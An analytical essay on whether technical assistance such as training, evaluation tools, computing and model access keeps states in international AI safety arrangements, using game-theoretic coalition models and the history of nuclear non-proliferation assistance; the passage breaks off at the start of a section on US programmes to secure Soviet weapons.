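# Does technical capacity-building keep states in multilateral AI safety cooperation?

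## What capacity-building is and how it could hold an agreement together

Capacity-building is assistance that makes a lasting improvement in a government's ability to do part of its work, such as inspecting a laboratory, drafting a law, or testing a computer program. It comes as training, tools, new institutions, money, or access to things the government could not get by itself. States and international bodies have attached such help to treaties for decades, for two reasons. The first is to help governments that intend to keep a promise but lack the people or instruments to do it. The second is to persuade governments to join an agreement, or stay in it, when they otherwise see too little benefit in doing so.

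Both reasons now appear in artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that already test advanced AI systems offer training, software and access to governments that do not, partly in the hope of drawing them into shared safety arrangements and keeping them there. Whether such help keeps states in an agreement is an old question, and most of the thinking about it comes from pollution treaties and arms control.

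### What states do together on AI, and what they offer each other

So far, AI safety cooperation among states consists mostly of testing, research and talk. At the summit Britain hosted in 2023, more than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged risks from the misuse of advanced AI and from systems that do not behave as their makers intend (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Several governments then founded AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies, under various official names, that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union announced a network of these bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, its aim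 was to share findings about what AI models can do and where they fail, and to monitor incidents. These tasks demand much less of governments than a duty to hold back a dangerous model would.

The same article has a frank passage on how unequal the members are. Institutes live on public money and compete for staff with very rich AI companies; the British one opened an office in San Francisco to be near the talent. Plenty of countries can afford nothing like that. So the better equipped offer help, and it comes in several forms:

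- Training includes courses and also secondments, in which an expert from one institute works inside another for a while.
- Evaluation tools are the software and question sets that testers run against a model to find out, for instance, whether it will help with a cyberattack.
- Funding pays for salaries, travel and equipment.
- Computing power matters because testing large models takes a lot of specialised chips. Britain and Canada agreed to share theirs for safety research.
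- Model access comes in grades. A tester with "black-box" access can only send the model questions and read its answers, while "white-box" access opens up the model's inner workings.

These forms of capacity-building differ in whether the provider can withdraw them. A provider can cut off access to a model within hours, but it can't take back the training it has given officials or the tools a state has copied.

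The provider is the state or organisation that gives the help. A partner state is one that receives it, or that cooperates within an arrangement it does not lead. An arrangement is any standing form of cooperation among states, from an informal network to a treaty organisation. Conditionality means that a provider makes its help depend on membership or on meeting obligations.

### Staying in, pulling together, obeying, lasting

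"The aid kept them in" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Participation means formally joining an agreement and remaining a member. It is easy to count from signatures, ratifications and notices of withdrawal, but a state can easily remain a member while breaking the rules. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, while it secretly developed them. The convention had no inspectors, and defectors revealed the program.

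That case is a failure of compliance, where compliance means doing what the agreement requires. Behaviour that somebody else has checked is good evidence of compliance, while a state's own report is weak evidence, especially if the state has something to hide.

Cohesion is broader than continued membership. It is the degree to which members attend, contribute, comply and act together. Signs of it would include lending staff, sharing test results, paying dues and taking common positions. A state can do more damage to an agreement as a member than from outside. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, so one member can block a change. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists.

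Durability means that participation and cohesion survive a shock, such as the end of funding or a change of government. Nobody can observe it before the shock. High attendance and good survey results while a programme is funded don't show whether participation will last after the funding ends. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, faced a different kind of shock. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but the treaty's means of checking them were gone.

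All four kinds of evidence also need a comparison with what the partner state would have done without help, because providers tend to assist friendly states, which might have stayed in the agreement anyway. The most informative cases are those in which similar states got different amounts of help, or in which the help stopped.

### Ten states and a costly promise

No court or police force can make states keep an agreement, so it lasts only as long as each member does better inside it than outside. Economists call an agreement that meets this test self-enforcing. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the problem. The research developed around pollution, but the logic applies to any restraint that burdens the state exercising it and benefits everyone, which in AI might mean keeping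 a powerful model off the market until testers have finished with it.

As a small example, suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5, and every state, itself included, gains 1. A state acting alone would therefore have a net loss of 2.5, so it will not restrain itself. If all ten did, each would have a net gain of 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, but each would still prefer to leave restraint to the other nine. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and a special case of the model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

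Now suppose states first choose whether to sign an agreement, and the signatories then decide together what is best for them as a group. With three signatories, restraint would leave each with 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they do nothing. With four, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. This gain is small, but it holds the agreement together, because if one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and the state that left would fall from 0.5 to 0. Outsiders have no reason to join, since they already get 4 without restraining themselves and a fifth member would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5.

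| States exercising restraint | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who quits gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, call a coalition profitable if every member does better than it would with no cooperation at all, and stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the example, every coalition from four to ten is profitable, but only the coalition of four is stable. In general, the stable size in Barrett's model is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit, here 3.5/1.

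Under this rule, all ten states will sign if the cost of restraint rises from 3.5 to 9.5, because every one of them is then indispensable. But each then gains only 0.5, or 5 in total. At a cost of 3.5, only four states sign, yet they produce a total gain of 26, out of the 65 that full cooperation would bring. Barrett's general conclusion is that large numbers of states can sustain full cooperation only when there is not much to gain from it. A large membership therefore does not prove that an agreement is achieving anything difficult.

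The number four depends on the figures chosen. In a worked example from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, ten identical countries choose how much pollution to prevent, at a cost that rises the more they prevent. The stable agreement in this example has three members, because a fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. Total benefits rise from 38,000 with no agreement to 57,200 with three members, and would reach 200,000 if all ten countries cooperated, so the agreement captures about an eighth of the possible gain.

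### Paying a fifth state to join

Assistance can serve as a side payment, which is a benefit that a state receives in return for joining or staying, separate from the benefit of the agreement itself. The fifth state loses 2.5 by joining (it gets 1.5 inside and 4 outside), so it needs a side payment of 2.5. Its joining raises each founder's payoff from 0.5 to 1.5. If the four founders split the payment equally, each pays 0.625 and keeps 0.875, which is still more than 0.5, so they can fund it without outside money.

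In a coalition of five, each of the four founders has a reason to leave, because no single member is indispensable any more. If one founder leaves, the remaining four still benefit from restraint, so the founder who left gets 4 instead of 0.875. The bigger coalition survives only if something binds the founders to stay and keep paying.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) showed in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* that a coalition can expand by financing transfers out of its own gains, but only with some form of commitment. With commitment, it can grow to include every state. In the ten-state example, each new member requires a transfer of 2.5 and brings the four founders a combined 4, so the founders profit from recruiting all six outsiders and end up with 2.75 each. The temptation to leave also grows, since a founder who deserted the coalition of ten would get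 9.

Ansink and Withagen (2016), in *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters*, quote the economist Michael Finus's objection that "assuming enough commitment, any problem of cooperation can trivially be solved". The objection is fair, and the result is better read as showing where the agreement is weak. In this model the donors have the strongest reason to leave, although people who worry about aid and treaties usually worry about the recipient.

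Ansink and Withagen point out that a recruit might also "take the money and run", accepting the transfer and then declining to change its conduct. They consider a different kind of donor as well, a state that pays others to join while staying out itself. Under mild conditions on costs and benefits, such supporters exist in equilibrium and every group gains from their presence. In the ten-state example, however, holding five members in place without any commitment would require paying each of them 2.5, or 12.5 in total, while the five remaining outsiders together gain only 5 from the larger coalition.

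Paying states to join also raises a problem of both fairness and incentives. The recruit ends up with 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, while the founders who paid for it have 0.875. Any state that expects others to pay it to join later therefore has good reason not to be a founder. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, examined this effect in climate negotiations, where the prospect of receiving transfers can weaken a country's incentive to commit.

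The ten states in the example are identical, but real states differ greatly in their AI capabilities. A few countries host the companies that train the most advanced models. A state without such a company gives up little through restraint and benefits others little, so its 3.5 and its 1 are both smaller. It may still contribute by reporting incidents in its territory or refusing to host a developer fleeing another country's rules. Carraro and Siniscalco report simulations with unequal countries that support the main results, but those simulations concerned pollution, which every country emits. For AI, the example helps identify which incentives matter but can't be used to predict how many states will sign.

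### When the aid ends

Side payments have to continue for the fifth state to stay. If the founders stop paying after some years, because a budget ran out or a new government lost interest, the state again gets 1.5 inside the arrangement and 4 outside. It then leaves, because past payments don't change that comparison.

Capacity-building might be different, because the recruit still has the skills it gained after the aid ends. Suppose those skills are worth 3 a year. Whether they keep the recruit in the agreement depends on where they are useful.

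If the skills are worth 3 only inside the arrangement, the recruit has 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 as a member and 4 as an outsider, so it stays, even though it has received no money since the aid ended. If the skills are worth 3 anywhere, it still has 4.5 as a member, but its outside option (what it would have if it left or never joined) rises to 4 + 3 = 7. It then leaves with its new skills, and it would have left without the training too.

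Real skills fall somewhere between fully portable and useful only inside the agreement. In the example, the recruit stays only if leaving would lose it more than 2.5 of the skills' 3 units of value, so it leaves if more than half a unit is portable. A rival offer can also draw it away. Even if the skills work only inside the agreement, the recruit gets 4.5 by staying and 4 by leaving, so any other arrangement that offered it more than 0.5 to switch would win it. Rival arrangements are possible in theory as well as in practice. Carraro and Siniscalco describe simple climate models in which states that reject one agreement may form another, and in these models several blocs emerge and never a single agreement among all states.

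A state can use some kinds of AI assistance only while it belongs to the agreement. These include other members' confidential test results, a place in joint testing exercises, and access to unreleased models if the provider reserves it for members. A testing team that has built its routines around them would lose much of its usefulness once its government withdrew. A state that left would still keep the full value of machine learning degrees and freely downloadable evaluation tools, and most of the value of general training in how to run an institute.

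Development agencies usually count help as a success when the recipient can manage alone, but a government that can manage alone has the best alternative to staying in the agreement. Providers who want their help to keep a state in therefore have to leave it dependent on something. That dependence may be benign, like a telephone user's dependence on other people having telephones, or the partner state may feel controlled by it.

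Economists call the benign version issue linkage. Negotiators tie the agreement that has a free-rider problem to a second one that benefits only its members. Carraro and Siniscalco's example is technological cooperation, which works when little of the new knowledge leaks to non-members. They also point out, as AI providers may recognise, that shared technology gives members less of an edge over competitors as more members share it. At some size the existing members would rather keep newcomers out, so the benefit that holds a small club together can also stop it from growing.

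A provider could instead promise to continue the aid for as long as the partner complies. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, explain why such promises are weak. In their model, a core group repeatedly negotiates an arrangement that is also meant to influence states outside the talks. Because those states are not there to claim their share, the core can drop its promises to them at each renegotiation. It therefore cannot credibly offer them rewards that extend beyond the next round of talks. If the talks reopen every period, only payment within the period works, but promises are worth more when talks are less frequent. By that reasoning, a fund that already holds several years of money should do more to keep a partner state cooperating than a pledge that ministers revisit every year.

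The timing of payments within a programme also matters. *Financial Transfers*, a paper on climate agreements from the New Zealand institute Motu, finds that paying after a country has committed its investment, but before any results appear, gives the widest scope for cooperation. Paying on results requires the smallest transfers in cases where it produces cooperation. If donors can bind themselves in advance to pay on results, they get both advantages. Donors' ability to commit is the limiting factor here as well.

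Training might also lower the cost of restraint, because an institute with good tools can check a model faster. In the ten-state example, though, this cannot by itself keep the recruit in the agreement. The recruit would get 5 minus its new cost inside and 4 outside, so the cost would have to fall below 1. At that level, the state would restrain itself even with no agreement. A lower cost is still useful, mainly to states that already want to comply, but there is a long-running dispute about how many such states there are.

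### Do states break promises because they cannot keep them?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known case that states often breach treaties without intending to. They assume that states have a general propensity to honour their treaties, and acknowledge that statistics could prove neither this nor the opposite view, that states comply only when it suits them. They consider deliberate, calculated violation rare, and trace most apparent breaches to three other causes: treaty language is ambiguous, social and economic change takes time, and governments often lack the capacity to do what they agreed to.

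Chayes and Chayes argue that the capacity a state needs to comply with a treaty depends on whose behaviour the treaty is meant to change. Any state, however poor, can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states do that. But a treaty to cut sulphur emissions is meant to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, so the government needs a law, detailed regulations, scientific judgement, inspectors and a budget. Chayes and Chayes describe a severe shortage of all this in developing countries. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully complied with the duty to report their yearly consumption of the chemicals concerned. A group of experts found that most of the governments that had not reported were in developing countries and mostly could not produce the figures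 without technical help, so punishing them would have been pointless.

AI resembles sulphur emissions in this respect, because private companies build most of the advanced models. A government that promised to keep those models safe would need people who can tell whether they are. If Chayes and Chayes are right, evaluation tools and training are among the main things a government would need to keep that promise.

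Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, are unconvinced. They accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, and they ask what kind of treaty produces such a record. In their analogy, a school board member cuts her orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters, hears very few wrong notes at their concerts, and concludes that rehearsals were a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. States also choose which commitments to take on. If they sign mainly what they would have done anyway, they will comply, but their high compliance rate won't show how they would handle a harder commitment.

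Downs and colleagues say the missing variable is depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their illustrative model of two states that cut tariffs, a 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so deterring it takes longer retaliation. At about 37 percent, even endless retaliation is only just enough. On this argument, agreements stay shallow without enforcement.

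They also cite cases in which a lack of capacity was plainly not the problem. Under the naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War, the Japanese cruiser Atago was built 20 percent larger than announced, which a shortage of shipbuilders would not explain. Rich countries broke fishing agreements although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. For decades, tankers discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. Compliance became nearly perfect under a rule that required particular equipment on board. Inspectors could see the equipment, and ports could enforce the rule by detaining a ship, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day.

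These examples show that incapacity does not explain everything, but not that it explains little, since Downs and colleagues say they chose them as counterexamples. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. The failures to submit ozone reports are hard to explain as deliberate evasion, because a government gains so little by not filing.

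Barrett thinks the two camps are partly addressing different questions. Chayes and Chayes consider members that fall short and leave aside states that never join, while Downs and colleagues treat the two together. The distinction matters because customary law obliges states to keep the treaties they have signed, but nothing obliges them to sign. Barrett therefore supposes, in line with Chayes and Chayes, that every signatory complies perfectly, and finds that the stable coalition is no larger. The ten-state example already assumes full compliance by its four signatories, and the other six states still stay out.

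So a programme may do everything Chayes and Chayes ask of it, making willing but incapable governments competent, and still have no effect on which states belong to the agreement. If incapacity was the obstacle, weak administrations should begin to meet their obligations once help arrives, including the burdensome ones, and continue after it stops. If Downs and colleagues are right, help will improve reporting and attendance but make little difference once an obligation becomes burdensome. Sharing test results voluntarily imposes very little burden, so good attendance at the Network's meetings is weak evidence for either side.

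## Nuclear assistance under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Renouncing nuclear weapons is a much more demanding commitment than sharing test results. Almost every state has made it under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. In return, the members promised to help one another use nuclear technology peacefully. If assistance can hold states to any demanding agreement, its effect should be visible in this treaty.

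The promise not to build nuclear weapons constrains only governments that might want them, though. Most of the roughly 190 members never had a weapons programme to give up, and each is safer if its neighbours have none either. They give up close to nothing by keeping the promise, so they would stay in the treaty without assistance. The informative cases are the twenty or so states that have at some point tried to get a bomb.

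### The terms of the bargain

Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their arsenals for the time being. Under Articles II and III, every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards. These are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (the Agency), meant to show that nobody has diverted civilian nuclear material into a weapon. Under Article IV, every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge, with the needs of developing countries in mind. Article VI requires all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

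No article of the treaty sets an amount of help or provides a way for states to complain if they are dissatisfied with what they receive. In practice, help comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's own programme and from states with nuclear industries, which sell or give technology directly to other states under bilateral agreements.

### Projects, money and who may apply

The Agency's technical cooperation programme runs in two-year cycles. A government proposes projects that fit a plan it has agreed with the Agency, staff in Vienna check that the projects are feasible and safe, and the Agency's 35-state Board of Governors approves them. The Agency then provides visiting experts, fellowships abroad, training courses and equipment. Much of this help supports work that has little to do with reactors, such as radiotherapy for cancer patients, breeding hardier crops and tracing groundwater.

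Member states finance most of this assistance through voluntary contributions to a Technical Cooperation Fund. Each has a suggested share of an annual target, and recipients add 5 percent of the cost of their national projects. In the early 2020s the target was roughly €90 million a year and about 150 countries and territories took part, so the average was about €600,000 each. That amount can help a cancer clinic, but it is trivial for a government deciding whether to build a nuclear weapon.

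American officials present the programme as a reward for non-proliferation. In a speech to an Agency conference, *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, US assistant secretary of state Ford (2018) counted it among the benefits that the non-proliferation regime brings to the developing world. Legally, however, a state qualifies by belonging to the Agency, whether or not it has joined the treaty. The Agency is more than a decade older than the treaty, and its statute bars it from attaching political conditions of its own to its help. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, but they belong to the Agency and can apply for projects like any other member, provided they promise not to use the help for weapons. Because the help is open to states outside the treaty, it can't keep a state in the treaty. Anyone proposing an AI counterpart of the Agency would also have to choose whether to help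 states that stay outside the related agreement.

Trade in reactors and fuel comes closer to being a benefit reserved for members. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting states coordinate their rules, followed in 1992. A state with a secret weapons site can't easily accept that condition. But suppliers have made an exception for a partner they valued. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactor components to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty.

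In his 2008 political science dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann found that such favouritism was common. Suppliers mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies. States that had legally renounced nuclear weapons were less likely to receive civilian nuclear technology than states that had not, and states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive it. If Fuhrmann is right, suppliers did nearly the opposite of what the treaty's bargain called for.

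### Whether peaceful help leads to weapons

Civilian nuclear assistance also carries a risk that supplying ozone-friendly refrigerators does not, because it can help the recipient build weapons. Reactors that generate electricity also produce plutonium, and physicists who can run them have some of the knowledge needed to design a weapon. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists appeared to raise the risk.

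An earlier version of this analysis, in Fuhrmann's dissertation, reports effect sizes. For each country and year, Fuhrmann counted all agreements to date that entitled the country to foreign technology, materials or know-how, reasoning that knowledge cannot be taken back. Fuhrmann then used a statistical model to estimate the chance that a state with no weapons programme would start one in a given year, controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government. Each additional agreement raised that chance by 11 percent, an industrial base by 325 percent and a long-running military rivalry by 868 percent. A country would need about 22 more agreements to match the effect of one rivalry.

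One of Fuhrmann's worked figures looks too low. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when its weapons programme began, and Fuhrmann puts its chance of starting a programme 88 percent higher in 1978 than in 1968. That is eight times the 11 percent increase for each agreement. But in this kind of model the increases compound, like interest, so eight more agreements should raise the chance by about 130 percent, other things being equal.

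The bigger worry is that the estimate rests on few cases. Little more than a dozen states began a weapons programme in the half-century studied, and the fuller versions of the model have about that many explanatory variables. An extra agreement adds less than 2 percent when no other variables are included, so the 11 percent appears only after the adjustments. The count of agreements is also crude, because it treats an agreement to train a few physicists the same as one to build a reactor. The finding may still be right, but the 11 percent is too uncertain to treat as a precise measurement.

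The apparent effect of signing the treaty depends heavily on when each weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about those dates. With one published list, states that had signed were about 90 percent less likely to begin a programme. With another, the effect was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to the 2009 article. Kroenig had already argued elsewhere that which states get nuclear weapons is explained by a narrow class of help, consisting of weapons designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Fuhrmann found no robust evidence that such sensitive transfers lead states to start weapons programmes. These positions can be reconciled, because sensitive help could affect whether a state finishes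 a weapon even if general help affects whether it wants one.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) is the study most relevant to the treaty's bargain because it examines the Agency's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier research had left out. Brown and Kaplow found that states were more likely to have weapons programmes if they received the Agency's help with the fuel cycle, meaning the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. This link concerns only fuel-cycle assistance, so it is not an argument against supplying radiotherapy machines.

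### Who asks for help

All of these findings have the same weakness. A government that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to ask for training and research reactors first, so the help would precede the weapons programme without having caused it. Fuhrmann's own finding that suppliers gave more technology to states already pursuing weapons is some evidence that this happens.

Iran shows why the start date assigned to a weapons programme matters. One of the two lists dates Iran's first programme to 1985, the other to 1974. Any cooperation agreement that Iran signed in the late 1970s could have caused a programme that began in 1985, but not one that began in 1974. Controlling for rivalries and wealth doesn't solve this problem, because those controls don't capture what a government privately intends. A cleaner test would use changes in assistance that happened for the provider's own reasons,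 such as a budget cut at the Agency.

Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied what happened in countries that built nuclear power stations. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor running or under construction and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 that did pursue them after 1954, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina had a reactor in operation when it began pursuing weapons. Miller concluded that countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to get them once they tried. This doesn't flatly contradict Fuhrmann, who counted agreements of every kind, including many with countries that never built a power station.

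Miller's explanation is that an energy programme makes a bomb easier to build, but also brings foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies into the country and gives other governments something to cut off. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Of those 12, 11 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that relies on imported fuel can lose its electricity if it breaks its promise not to build a bomb. Imported fuel is therefore like the skills in the ten-state example that are useful only inside the agreement, whereas a physics degree is just as useful outside it.

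Outside help may even slow a weapons programme. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation often hampers the growth of weapons capacity in developing countries. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, observes that the states which seek help are often the ones least able to use it. Montgomery's example is the illicit network through which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan supplied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a model that its European owner had already abandoned. Pakistan took about six years to get its version working, against an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Assistance can evidently fail when it provides tools without the experience needed to use them, whatever the provider's motive.

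### North Korea and Iran

Only one state has announced its withdrawal from the treaty and gone through with it. One case is not enough for a statistical study of whether assistance prevents withdrawal, so we can only examine the details of that case.

The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists, starting in the late 1950s, and completed a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet government made membership a condition for supplying nuclear power stations. The stations were a side payment for joining, but the Soviet Union never supplied them. By the time it joined, North Korea was already building a larger reactor of its own, better suited to producing plutonium. When the Agency's inspectors finally gained access in 1992, their analysis suggested that the country had probably produced enough plutonium for one or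 two bombs.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in 1993 and suspended the notice just before it would have taken effect. On 10 June 1994 the Agency's Board responded to continued obstruction of its inspectors by stopping all assistance to the country except medical projects. Three days later North Korea quit the Agency, though not the treaty. Cutting off assistance did not bring the country back into compliance, but it probably did not cause the departure either, since the dispute was about inspections and the sums were small.

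Four months later, the United States offered much larger assistance in a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium production, and a consortium led by the United States would build it two power reactors and deliver fuel oil each year until they were running. The freeze held for about eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it exploded a plutonium bomb in October 2006.

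This looks much like the fifth state in the ten-state example, which stays while the founders pay and leaves when they stop. The comparison is imperfect because relations with Washington were collapsing for other reasons, and North Korea had begun looking for a way around the freeze while the oil was still arriving. The deal restrained North Korea on one route to a bomb for as long as it lasted. The Soviet training was still useful to North Korea after every arrangement had ended.

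Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty both times its nuclear assistance was cut. Fuhrmann recounts in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the United States gave the country a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it and "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium. The United States did this partly to strengthen a military alliance and influence Iran's oil prices. The assistance ended with the revolution of 1979. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran ran secret plutonium experiments on material irradiated in the American reactor. In 2007, under United Nations sanctions, the Agency's Board cut or restricted about 20 of its technical projects in Iran.

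A likely reason Iran stayed in the treaty is that Article IV benefits it even without outside help. Miller notes that a state can invoke its right to peaceful technology to justify plants that could make bomb material, as Iran has done. Such a state has good reason to remain a member whether or not it complies. After assistance stopped, North Korea left and Iran stayed, but the assistance did not produce lasting compliance in either country.

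### The review conference of 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the outcomes of these conferences are a rough measure of its cohesion. The most recent one ended on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, without an agreed document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before, although an early first draft had brought the delegates remarkably close to agreement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

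The 2026 Review Conference failed over disputes other than technical assistance. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributed the failure to passages about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. Negotiators had already cut the text considerably. By the last day, Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported, they had removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and all mention of ridding the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons. The remaining line on Iran, which said it must never develop such weapons, was still in the brackets that mark disagreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, saw a pattern, since the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over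 a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blamed the war in Iran and partly the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious talk of disarmament.

Peaceful uses caused some friction, and *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) lists them among the continuing divisions. Yet delegates kept affirming their support for that part of the treaty, as they did for the rest. These conferences are a harsh test because they decide by consensus, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does. Even so, it is hard to find a sign that decades of technical help won the providers any goodwill on the questions that divided delegates, although the treaty's membership stayed intact.

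### Alliances and pressure

Most of the usual explanations for why states forgo nuclear weapons treat the treaty as irrelevant or marginal, according to a memo for a 2016 Stanton Foundation panel. These explanations include the search for security, inducements from great powers, alliances and domestic economics. On this view, states forgo the bomb because a nuclear-armed ally protects them or because a great power has made clear the consequences of building it.

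The protection argument explains West Germany and Japan well. It does not explain as well why Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, which all started nuclear energy programmes but had no nuclear-armed ally, never went further than considering a weapon. Protection also did not reliably stop states from seeking weapons. France, South Korea and Taiwan all pursued them while allied to the United States. In Fuhrmann's model, an alliance with a nuclear power made no statistically significant difference to whether a state began a programme, though the variable may be too crude because it treats every alliance as equally reassuring.

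Pressure has a clearer record. In the 1970s the United States objected to planned sales of enrichment or plutonium-extraction technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in every case it stopped the sale at least in part or won tighter safeguards. It also had an unlikely partner. The historians in a forum published by H-Diplo (2015) describe the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, with no noble motive on either side. Two superpowers leaning on their own clients could account for much of the membership of the 1970s and 1980s. (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined in the 1990s, amid American help with securing Soviet weapons.)

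Pressure and assistance are hard to separate, however, because the threat was often to withhold assistance. A US government study in 1974 argued that commercial nuclear cooperation preserved American influence partly through "dependence on external supply". A state that had not imported a reactor had no fuel contract for suppliers to threaten. The most defensible reading is that most members stay because they don't want a bomb, and that pressure kept the harder cases in because suppliers could threaten to withhold reactors and fuel. The Agency's projects could hardly have provided such leverage, since they were small and open to members and non-members alike.

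### Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, contains a very similar promise but has almost no staff or money to carry it out. Under Article X, members undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology. They created no agency to arrange the exchange and no fund comparable to the nuclear one. Since 2006, a support office in Geneva with three or four staff has served the whole convention.

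Developing countries have complained for decades that richer members neglect Article X and even obstruct it by coordinating export controls on biological equipment among themselves. Western governments reply that the controls keep dangerous material away from weapons makers, and that ordinary health programmes already provide plenty of help. The dispute also affected talks on verification. In the 1990s negotiators worked on a protocol that would have combined inspections with an organisation to promote cooperation, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, so the convention gained neither the inspections nor the organisation.

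Members tried again in December 2022, setting up a working group to consider compliance, assistance and several other subjects together. At the end of 2024, a year before its deadline, the group failed to reach consensus on a package that included a mechanism for Article X. The next full review of the convention is due by 2027. Linking the subjects gives every faction something to gain from a deal, but it also lets any faction hold up assistance until it gets what it wants on inspections, or the reverse.

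The modest nuclear programme has probably spared the Non-Proliferation Treaty a dispute of this kind, because officials can at least point to a list of projects when a minister complains about Article IV. The programme's effect on membership is much harder to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable programme, yet it has nearly as many members, and no state has ever withdrawn from it. The comparison is imperfect because the convention has no inspections, so belonging to it places little burden on states.

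## American assistance to secure Soviet weapons, 1991 to 2015

The International Atomic Energy Agency's projects were too small to sway a government that wanted a bomb. The United States ran a far bigger programme, spending more than $13 billion over two decades to help governments in the former Soviet Union guard and destroy their weapons. Russia, its main partner, accepted the help for about twenty years and then ended most of it.

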